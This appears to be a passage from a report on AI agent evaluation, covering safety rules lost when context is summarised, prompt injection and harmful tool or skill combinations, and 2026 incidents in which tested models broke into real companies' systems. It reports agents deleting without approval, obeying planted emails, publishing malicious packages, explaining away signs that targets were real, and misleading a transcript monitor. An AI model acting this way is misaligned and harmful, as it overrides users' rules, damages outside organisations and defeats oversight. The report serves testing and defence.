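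In one session, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, so an agent reading it would have a new instruction as well as a missing one. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The agent cannot tell which entries come from the record and which the summarising model inferred. It also has little reason to look for a missing rule if it doesn't know anything is missing, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out.

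### Nine rules, seven models

Chen (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in June, described in *Governance Decay*. Each episode starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Some harmless work follows, and then the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The agent answers with one tool call, and a program checks whether the call breaks the rule.

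The main experiment had nine tasks, seven models, seven conditions and three repeats, or 1,323 episodes. Each condition therefore has 189 episodes, 27 per model. These are the percentages that broke the rule in three of the conditions:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
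| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received it. Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But with 27 episodes per cell, DeepSeek's 22-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance.

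Chen also had a judge model check whether each summary still contained the rule. Across five models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. Some of these summaries were written while an attacker was trying to get the rule removed. When three judge models rechecked 81 compaction episodes, the violation rates were 0% with the rule and 40% without it.

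Models that write careful summaries might also act more carefully, so that comparison alone can't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen therefore edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of episodes when it was removed from the summary, and in none when it was restored to the same summary. The model also never broke the rule when given an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so that amount of text did not by itself cause violations.

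### The model that writes the summary

GLM-5.1 looks like the safest model in the table, but the reason is its summaries. Chen had three models summarise and three models act, in every combination, on the five tasks with company-specific rules. Each cell gives the percentage of 15 episodes that broke the rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
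| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. The summariser has this much influence because the acting model sees only what the summariser keeps. All three models usually obey the rule when it is in the summary, but even a very obedient model has no rule to follow if the summary omits it.

The choice of agent affects the violation rate, and it matters far more when the summariser is bad. This contradicts Chen's claim that violations track the summariser and not the agent. Once DeepSeek's summary has lost the rule, the outcome depends on what the acting model would do without it, and the rates in the first row range from 33% to 93%. With GLM's summaries, they range only from 7% to 13%. By the earlier interaction formula, the gap between DeepSeek and Claude as agents is 93 − 33 − 13 +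 7 = 54 points larger with DeepSeek's summaries than with GLM's, with a standard error of about 18.

This makes the summarising model a safety setting, although users may treat it as a way to save money. OpenClaw lets users choose a separate model for summaries, and Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes a similar option for Docker's own agents as a way to use a cheaper, faster model. An evaluation report that names only the acting model omits the component that had the larger effect in this experiment.

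### Company rules and general safety norms

Five of Chen's nine tasks use rules that a model could not guess, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four involve actions that models often refuse without being told to, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 points on the first group and by 6 on the second. Once the written rule is gone, training still discourages the actions in the second group, but the agent has no other way to know about a rule like the spending limit.

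Yue's instruction belongs to the first group. Deleting old newsletters is normal for an email agent, and only her message made it wrong. A benchmark of widely recognised harms would therefore give little warning of this failure.

The place where a rule is stored also matters. In a test with three models, Chen put the same company rules in different parts of the context and measured how much compaction raised violations:

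| Where the rule was | Increase in violations, in points |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 |
| User's message | 50 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| Tool output | 33 |

The system message survives compaction here because the harness copies it unchanged and summarises the rest. After the incident, OpenClaw wrote to Yue that it had saved her approval rule to memory as a hard rule. Whether that would help next time depends on whether the harness reloads the memory after compaction or relies on the summariser to keep the rule.

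### Putting the rule back

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores rules separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The inserted rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed, so pinning did not make them refuse everything.

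Pinning more rules takes more tokens, and a hundred of similar length would take about 4,700. Chen found no violations, however, when the relevant rule was pinned alongside 15 others. Recognising what counts as a rule, which the harness must do first, is a harder problem. Chen notes that pinning works only for rules that can be quoted, which excludes expectations that a user never states. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick lasting instructions out of each user message. It captured about 93% of them overall, and 88% of those about what the agent may do, which is the kind Yue gave.

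A pinned rule is still only text, and the agent may not follow it. When Chen inserted a fake operator message cancelling the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced this to 10%, a difference of about four episodes in 60. Even without such a message, the agent in the email replay deleted something in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had repeated the instruction. In some of those sessions, it wrote its own approval, or asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn. A permission check in the harness's code, which the replay's delete tool lacked, would not have this weakness, because compaction rewrites the context but not the code.

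### From the laboratory to Yue's inbox

Chen deliberately set a tight word limit for summaries, so the 30% doesn't estimate how often OpenClaw loses an instruction. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88% and cut violations from 28% to 7%. Wang and colleagues found that, for histories of around 100,000 tokens, summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt averaged about 450 to 660 tokens, which is longer than any limit Chen tried.

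However, Chen's sessions were short, and long histories are harder to summarise. On one set of agent sessions, summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt kept 59% of opening instructions when the history was 50,000 tokens long, but only 36% at 100,000. The summaries averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one, so far more material has to fit into almost the same space. A larger inbox can therefore both trigger compaction and make the summary more likely to drop the instruction.

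Another difference is that the user in Chen's experiment asks for the forbidden action in every episode, whereas Yue asked only for suggestions. The email replay is closer to her case, but it tested one model on one mailbox. The main experiment also used only nine tasks, and the increase in violations ranged from 0 to 67 points across tasks, so a different set of rules could easily give a different average. A larger run with five of the models put the increase at 37 points, with a 95% interval from 31 to 43, but that interval applies only to the same nine tasks.

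Real sessions show a smaller loss overall, though not for instructions like Yue's. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 sessions between people and Claude Code and found that the next summary preserved 81% of 269 user instructions. It dropped 6.2% of those about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. They did not measure whether the agents then broke the lost instructions. In their own experiments, agents had begun cheating on a programming benchmark before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why the cheating started.

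Together, these studies make Yue's explanation plausible. Confirming it would require the summary that her agent read.

### Testing long sessions

The amount of work an agent receives can switch features on, so a test plan should treat it like a setting. Emails in the replay averaged about 340 tokens, so roughly 290 of them would be enough to reach the 100,000-token limit. A test with 200 emails might never trigger compaction, while one with 400 would. Changing the model can also move the limit. With a million-token window and compaction at 90%, it would be about 2,600 emails.

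Testing an agent after one compaction may not be enough either. In Chen's experiments, the violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues found that an average of 0.9 of a task's three anti-cheating rules were missing after the first summary and 1.9 after the tenth, because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule.

Testers can trigger compaction without building an enormous inbox. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets them set the number of tokens at which compaction starts, according to AISI's *Compaction*. A low threshold is an easy way to find out whether an agent can lose a rule at all. But a summary of a short history is more likely to preserve the rule, so the test may understate the loss in a long session, and some runs need realistic amounts of data. Testing a small and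 a large inbox, each with and without compaction, would separate the effect of the summary from that of length.

The test also has to place the rule where users would. Inspect's summary mode preserves the system message and the task's input messages, so a rule placed there would survive every compaction in the test but could disappear in a harness that summarises the user's first message. Yue gave her instruction in the middle of a session, so a test of her case should also give it mid-session.

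Task scores would not reveal the problem. When Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, scores barely changed for the two models that had million-token windows and compacted regularly. Those agents could reread their files to see what they had been building, but the rules existed only in the context. A useful test therefore checks separately whether the rule is still in the summary and whether the agent obeys it. The test report gives the session length, the number of compactions and the summarising model.

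## Tools and skills that are harmless alone and harmful together

Connecting one more tool can make an agent dangerous even if the tool is harmless by itself. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has three things at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
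- a way to send data out.

The theft relies on prompt injection, which works because language models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. For example, an attacker could email an agent and ask it to forward the user's password-reset messages. The attack works only if the agent reads the email, can see the user's other messages and can send mail.

If each of the three is an option, the theft needs all of them on. The four-run pairwise sample described earlier covers every pair of settings but never tests that combination:

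| Private data | Untrusted content | Sending | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | There is no attack and nothing to steal |
| Off | On | On | The attack arrives, but there is nothing private to steal |
| On | Off | On | The attacker's text never reaches the agent |
| On | On | Off | The data cannot leave |

A tester worried about theft should therefore use the opposite sample, with every setting switched, because it includes the dangerous combination.

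A single tool can combine several abilities that can be harmful together. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public issues (which anyone can write), read private code and publish changes. A tester who counted it as one option among many would miss that it has all three abilities.

An agent's ability to send data out is hard to switch off completely. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails without approval only to the user's own inbox. But those emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could leak data even if a tester had recorded sending as "off".

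### A rule that excludes the combination

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) excludes the dangerous combination instead of testing it. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- *A*: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- *B*: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- *C*: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. In a feature model, the rule is a constraint that removes one of the eight combinations of these properties. *C* is broader than Willison's third property because it includes actions such as deleting files. Willison welcomed this change in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because the trifecta covers only data theft.

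The rule has a drawback whichever property a developer removes. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, but then it could not summarise a stranger's email. It could work without private data, for instance in a test environment, but then it could not manage the user's real inbox. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, but that check would interrupt the user. Meta acknowledges that some useful agents, such as background processes, fit the rule badly.

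Following the rule does not make an agent safe. Willison later added to the same post that an agent with only *A* and *C* can still cause harm, although Meta's diagram had labelled that pair "safe". For example, a malicious web page could cause an agent to delete files that contain nothing private. Human approval is also a weak substitute for removing a property. Meta warns that users may confirm warnings blindly, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command. The rule also applies to one session at a time, but stored memory can carry an attacker's instruction into a later session.

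A team of agents can break the rule even if every member keeps it. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a simulated accounts department with five agents. Only the email agent could read suppliers' messages. It had no access to the company's records or bank, but it passed text to agents that did. Alhindi planted an email asking any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank details. In 40 runs, the request reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed the details 7 times. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment to that supplier would have used the false details.

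The main argument for excluding the combination is that filters often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Willison cites a study in which such attackers bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The Rule of Two does not depend on the quality of the test attacks, but it does require the excluded property to be absent, which the Copilot case shows can be difficult to guarantee.

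### One email tool with different scopes

A list of tools does not show how many of the three properties an agent has. Here is the same email tool with four different scopes:

| Rights and account | What the tool can reach | Private data | Untrusted content | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, real account | The user's mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read and draft, real account | The user's mail and drafts folder | Yes | Yes | Only if the user sends the draft |
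| Read, draft and send, real account | The user's mail and anyone's inbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read, draft and send, test account | Invented mail and anyone's inbox | No | Yes | Yes |

An evaluation report that lists only "email tool connected" could mean that the agent can read email, send it, or both. A test with send access alone could show whether the agent obeys an attacker's request to send something, but it could not expose real private data. A test with read access alone would show no theft by email, and that result would not apply to a user who later grants send access. Read access can also become dangerous if the user adds a web browser, because the agent can leak data in the address of a page it requests.

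OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar distinction for company systems, where a valid credential may give an agent access without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

Alhindi measured how much permissions matter when the visible tool list stays the same. An agent running on gpt-4o-mini faced 249 attack cases, three times each, in simulated banking and workplace chat systems. In one condition the agent could call every listed function, and in the other the operating system's kernel refused any call that the user's task did not need. Attack success fell from 48% to 7% with these restrictions.

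The 7% is close to a best case, because Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's solution to each task. A real administrator, who does not know the next task, would probably allow more. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of tasks with restricted permissions and 68% with full ones, but with only 37 tasks this difference could be due to chance. Every attack that still succeeded used functions the task needed, and about half used the payment function to send money to the attacker. Stopping these payments would require a limit on who can receive money.

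Restrictions can also lower attack rates by preventing the agent from working. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) found that execution failures in agents using web services affected both attacks and legitimate tasks. A test of restricted permissions should therefore also report how many legitimate tasks the agent completes.

### Skills that combine into harm

Skills are reusable packages of instructions, often with code that the agent can run. Users can download them from public registries such as ClawHub, and an agent can use several in one session.

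Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested pairs of skills in 150 simulated cases. One skill could only find things, such as a device or an access setting, and the other could act on them. Nine models attempted each case five times in each condition. An attempt counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the same target that the first skill had found. These are the rates when the request did not tell the agent to chain the skills:

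| Model | Acting skill alone | Both skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% |

With the finding skill alone, or with neither, the rate was 0% for every model. The average interaction is therefore 33.6 − 1.4 − 0 + 0 = 32.2 points. Low rates for single skills are expected, because the scoring requires both a discovery and an action. The last column shows that the same pairs led to harm in most attempts with DeepSeek-V4 and almost none with the two Claude models, so anyone reporting a test of a skill set needs to name the model.

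Two further experiments are weaker evidence about combining harmless skills. In one, a review skill endorsed another skill before the agent decided whether to install it. Across five models, the endorsement raised the average rate of harmful installations from 1.1% to 83.9%. But the endorsed skill was harmful by itself, so an accurate check of that skill could have caught it.

The other experiment measured how often ten models approved risky requests. Xie and colleagues report a 71.8% relative increase, from 15.7% to 27.0%. The 27.0% rate came from adding a related task description, without output from another skill. Strong advice from a skill raised the rate to 34.0%. In a subset of 52 cases, however, the rate was 18.4% when a skill reported plain findings and 35.1% with the related description alone. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from the context of the request rather than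 from combining skills.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, looked for harmful combinations among 4,000 public skills. For each of eight harmful behaviours, such as stealing credentials, they selected 70 pairs whose functions together could produce it. Each of three security scanners passed about 98% of the selected skills. The researchers then ran the pairs in OpenClaw inside a sandbox and counted an attack as successful only if the harm occurred there.

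When the request helped the agent connect the two skills, unmodified pairs caused harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini. After the researchers used feedback from failed runs to rewrite both skills' instructions, the rates rose to 73.8% and 32.1%, and the scanners still passed 92% to 97% of the skills.

A separate comparison used requests that contained only a harmless task:

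| How the researchers chose the pairs | Unmodified | Both skills rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that together cover the harmful behaviour | 17.0% | 52.3% |
| Similarity to the harmful behaviour | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 4.5% |

The 17.0% figure comes from pairs that someone selected to cause harm, so it probably overstates the risk for a typical user. The figure for random pairs may understate that risk, because people tend to install skills that work well together. The rates for rewritten skills apply when an attacker can get altered versions of both skills installed.

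### Helpful skills and harmful requests

A skill can also increase risk without giving the agent any new ability. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without helpful skills, keeping the model, tools and permissions the same. Five models handled 316 pairs of related requests, one harmless and one harmful, from three benchmarks covering online services, computer use and a simulated household robot. For each request, the agents with skills received the three most relevant ones from a collection based on successful harmless tasks.

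The skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 points on average. They raised the share of harmful requests that led to at least one unsafe action by the same amount, from 43.1% to 53.4%. This share rose for every model on every benchmark. In one example, an agent refused to microwave a phone, but when given a skill, it did so despite recognising the danger.

Extra text does not explain the increase:

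| Text added to the context | Harmful requests with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Unrelated text of similar length | 39.1% |
| Random skills | 43.4% |
| Relevant skills | 53.4% |

The step-by-step instructions seem to matter most. For Qwen3-30B, removing them from the relevant skills lowered the rate by 7.7 to 19.4 points, depending on the benchmark.

It is less clear that the skills made the models less cautious. An agent may take no unsafe action because it refuses or because it tries and fails, and the unsafe-action rate does not distinguish the two. Skills that make agents more competent would raise both success on harmless tasks and unsafe actions, and both rose here. With skills, 50 of Qwen3-30B's 151 safe runs became unsafe, while 11 of its 165 unsafe runs became safe. The phone example looks like a loss of caution, but the study does not report how many such cases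 there were. Most of the models were also small and open-weight, and even without skills, several took unsafe actions in more than half of their runs on some benchmarks.

A monitor that checked each action before it ran removed much of the risk that skills added. On the household benchmark, skills raised Qwen3-30B's unsafe-action rate by 15.4 points without the monitor and by 5.3 points with it. On the online-services benchmark, the monitor cut the increase from 7.9 points to zero.

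The two kinds of risk require different tests. A tester has to run skills together to find harmful combinations, and has to repeat harmful requests after adding a helpful skill to find the effect Zhang and colleagues describe, even if the agent's tools and permissions have not changed.

### What checks before installation can establish

Zhou and colleagues give a simple proof that checking skills separately cannot establish the safety of a set. They represent what a skill can do as every ordered sequence of its distinct capabilities. A skill with two capabilities allows four sequences: each one alone, and both in either order. Two such skills with no capability in common have four capabilities between them, which allow

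$$4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64$$

sequences of one to four steps. Checking each skill separately covers 4 + 4 = 8 of them. The other 56 become possible only when both skills are installed, and any of them could be harmful. If the whole set is safe, each skill must be safe too, but the reverse does not follow.

Checking skills individually is still useful for rejecting them, because removing a malicious skill makes every set that contained it safer. According to *ASTELD* (2026), the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in its first audit of ClawHub, and later reports raised the total to 1,184.

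Checking skills one at a time can also record each skill's capabilities, so that software can later examine the skills together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,520 skills from ClawHub. Its scanner found 651 skills that had no forbidden combination of capabilities on their own. It then flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills, most often because one skill could read files and the other could use the network.

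Most of the flags were false alarms. After a human review of 200 flagged matches, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% were real risks, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. If the different flags on a pair tend to be right or wrong together, roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. A user who installed 20 of the 651 skills at random would have 190 pairs, about eight of them risky on average. The check takes less than a millisecond, so speed is no obstacle, but users may learn to ignore a warning that is wrong four times out of five. The check would also miss a helpful skill that adds no new capability but makes harmful requests easier to carry out.

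### Whether the largest tool set gives an upper bound

If an agent were always most dangerous with every tool connected, evaluators could test that configuration and apply the result to all smaller ones. This reasoning works for an attacker who fully controls the agent, because such an attacker can ignore any tool that does not help. Let *S* be a smaller tool set contained in a larger one, *T*. If *A*(*S*) is the set of action sequences possible with *S*, and *H*(*a*) is the harm from sequence *a*, then

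$$\max_{a \in A(S)} H(a) \le \max_{a \in A(T)} H(a)$$

Alhindi tested this kind of attacker by replacing the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when it could call every function, and in 67 when it could call only the functions the user's task needed.

The inequality assumes that adding tools leaves every old sequence possible. It also concerns the worst sequence, while an attack success rate depends on what the model does, which extra tools can change. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request with different skills installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, but in only 11 or 12 of 18 with one or two skills. The samples are small and cover text replies rather than actions, and Zhang and colleagues found that relevant skills had the opposite effect. Still, Wang and colleagues' results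 show that an evaluator cannot assume every added skill raises the rate.

A new tool can also lower risk by replacing a more dangerous way of doing the same job. In Alhindi's accounts department, the email agent read each supplier's entire message. Alhindi replaced that agent with a small program, with no language model, that returned only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The planted request no longer reached any agent, and runs with a changed account fell from 7 of 40 to 0 of 40. If the two designs were equally safe, a difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time.

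This works when the agents need only a few fixed facts. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar design for bug reports that require some interpretation. A separate model with no access to the project reads the report, and a program passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the main agent. An attacker who controls the separate model can cause a wrong answer but cannot send the main agent an instruction.

In both designs, the protection depends on removing access to the original text. If the accounts team had gained the new program but kept its email agent, the attacker's request could still have spread. A missing tool can also lead an agent to improvise. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent edited a project's state file after it failed to find the expected command. Before assuming that a low attack rate measured with the largest tool set also holds for a smaller one, an evaluator therefore needs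 to check what the agent would use in place of each missing tool.

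## When the test environment was not set up as described: the 2026 cybersecurity evaluation incidents

An evaluator can also be wrong about which abilities an agent lacks. In seven test runs, Anthropic's models entered real organisations' computer systems from environments that Anthropic believed had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed six of these runs in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added the seventh and a much longer analysis in September.

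All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's machine. Irregular, a security testing company, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could search. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do.

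### How Anthropic found the incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations. Within a day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed them before, and neither had the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached.

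The AI agent Anthropic had used for this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. A further search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it regarded the outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
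| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's system and read personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered a real company's system and took data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered one outside system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

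### Anthropic's revised judgement of the models

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had pursued the task recklessly. The company said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It found no sign that the models had hidden evidence or pursued goals of their own. METR has agreed to investigate independently, which matters because Anthropic is judging its own models.

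The change of view rests partly on resampling, in which researchers restarted a recorded run at a chosen point, edited the text the model had received, and checked whether it acted differently. Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed this (67%), but a notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, so its behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission.

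Mythos 5, by contrast, went ahead in about 45% of reruns whether the evidence of a real network was weaker or stronger, even though stronger evidence raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when given immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

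The internal model probably stopped by chance. When researchers resampled from that point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns.

### The cases at Google and Meta

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the fictional target shared its name with a real company and that internet access was available by mistake. Gemini stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's view that the incidents caused no damage and were not a case of misalignment. Anthropic had leaned towards a similar explanation in July, before it resampled the transcripts.

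Meta confirmed a case in August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement from Meta's spokesperson, who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Little else is public about Meta's setup.

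Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that engineers normally check whether a fictional name belongs to a real company, but this time missed a little-known website. It traces the problem to a single scenario, although Anthropic's three July incidents each involved a different scenario. It adds that the model's instructions gave the target's internal addresses, whereas Anthropic says that its prompts did not restrict the search. Both statements can be true, because instructions can give an address without forbidding the model to look elsewhere.

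The companies may not have agreed on the correct setup. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such evaluations typically had internet access. If the source is right, "no internet access" was Anthropic's understanding of the configuration, which nobody had checked against Irregular's.

### What the runs measured

At least three configurations are involved in interpreting the results from Anthropic's runs:

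| | Planned test | Test as run | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off | On | Depends on the user's settings |
| Description in the prompt | Simulation without internet | Simulation without internet | Usually a real task |
| Safeguards against cyberattacks | Off | Off | On |
| Task | Attack a fictional target | Attack a fictional target | Rarely an attack |

A report based on the prompt would describe the environment in the first column, but the transcripts come from the environment in the second. A capability score from these runs could be too high, because a model might find help online that would be unavailable in a sealed environment, or too low, because it might waste its session on outside systems and miss a solution it could have found. The harmful actions also can't be used to estimate a rate for the planned test, because a sealed network would have prevented them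 whatever the model intended.

The effect of the false description may also have depended on the network being open. In a sealed environment, a model is right to treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic says the models might have behaved differently if they had been told about the internet access, but it doesn't report testing an accurate prompt with internet access in the original environments.

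The runs also do not show how often such harm would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal model. Anthropic suspects that the internal model's figure was low because its run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode's instructions permit.

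A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that agents can act unsafely even when network access is configured as intended. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. These were nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent, since some agents reused accounts that others had left behind.

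AISI configured the network as intended but misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. Some agents acted the same way with correct prompts, so the error cannot explain every case. Because AISI knows that the internet was on and the safeguards were off, it can at least say which configuration the ten cases occurred under.

### What an agent can learn about its own test

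An agent's beliefs about its configuration can affect a result even when every setting is correct. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports an experiment with OpenClaw, the agent from the inbox incident. Researchers placed it in a sandbox whose only outside network access was initially a connection to language models, and asked it to learn what it could about its situation. It worked out that it was in an evaluation, identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name from a username, and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand model names.

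The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. AISI adds that removing everything may not help, because an empty environment also suggests a test. The researchers had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what information was available but not how often an agent would look for it unprompted.

Such knowledge can make a test too favourable or too harsh. An agent that recognises a test might behave more carefully than usual, or deliberately underperform to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. But an agent might also do something harmful because it thinks that nothing in a simulation is real. Let *b* be the share of runs in which the agent believes it is in a test, *h*<sub>1</sub> its rate of harm in those runs, and *h*<sub>0</sub> its rate in the others. Its overall risk is

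$$R = b\,h_1 + (1-b)\,h_0$$

If the tested and deployed configurations have identical settings and tasks, and differ only in how often the agent holds this belief, the gap between them is

$$R(t)-R(d) = (b_t-b_d)(h_1-h_0)$$

Agents will usually suspect a test more often during a test than outside one, so *b<sub>t</sub>* is normally larger than *b<sub>d</sub>*. The test then understates the risk if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, and overstates it if the agent behaves worse.

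Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents seems to be a case of the second kind. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of 150 runs, but only when it had said it believed its environment was simulated, which was true. If it formed that belief a tenth as often in equally difficult real situations, and never caused harm otherwise, the rate there would be about 3%. This estimate assumes that the stated belief controls the behaviour, which looks wrong for Mythos 5, whose actions barely changed when its stated belief did.

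The agent's belief that its environment is simulated can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that this was the case. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's prose, which protects it from this error.

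### Checking the configuration from inside

Several organisations have since introduced or suggested checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The company says it follows these practices too and has resumed outside evaluations with them in place. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) proposes start-up checks for deployed agents in general.

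| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed | In use, according to Anthropic |
| Have the model try to escape under supervision before the real runs | In use, according to Anthropic |
| Confirm that the task has a solution within its scope | In use, according to Anthropic; AISI is adding similar checks |
| Stop a run when the model leaves its scope | In use, according to Anthropic; AISI is introducing live monitoring |
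| Recheck fictional names before each run | Planned by Irregular |
| Test policies, sandbox settings, logging and network rules at start-up | Proposed by Dehghantanha |
| Sign a record of the policy and tools loaded, and store hashes of the prompts | Proposed by Dehghantanha |

Anthropic also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A claim that the agent has no internet access is false if the network turns out to be open, but the instruction still applies.

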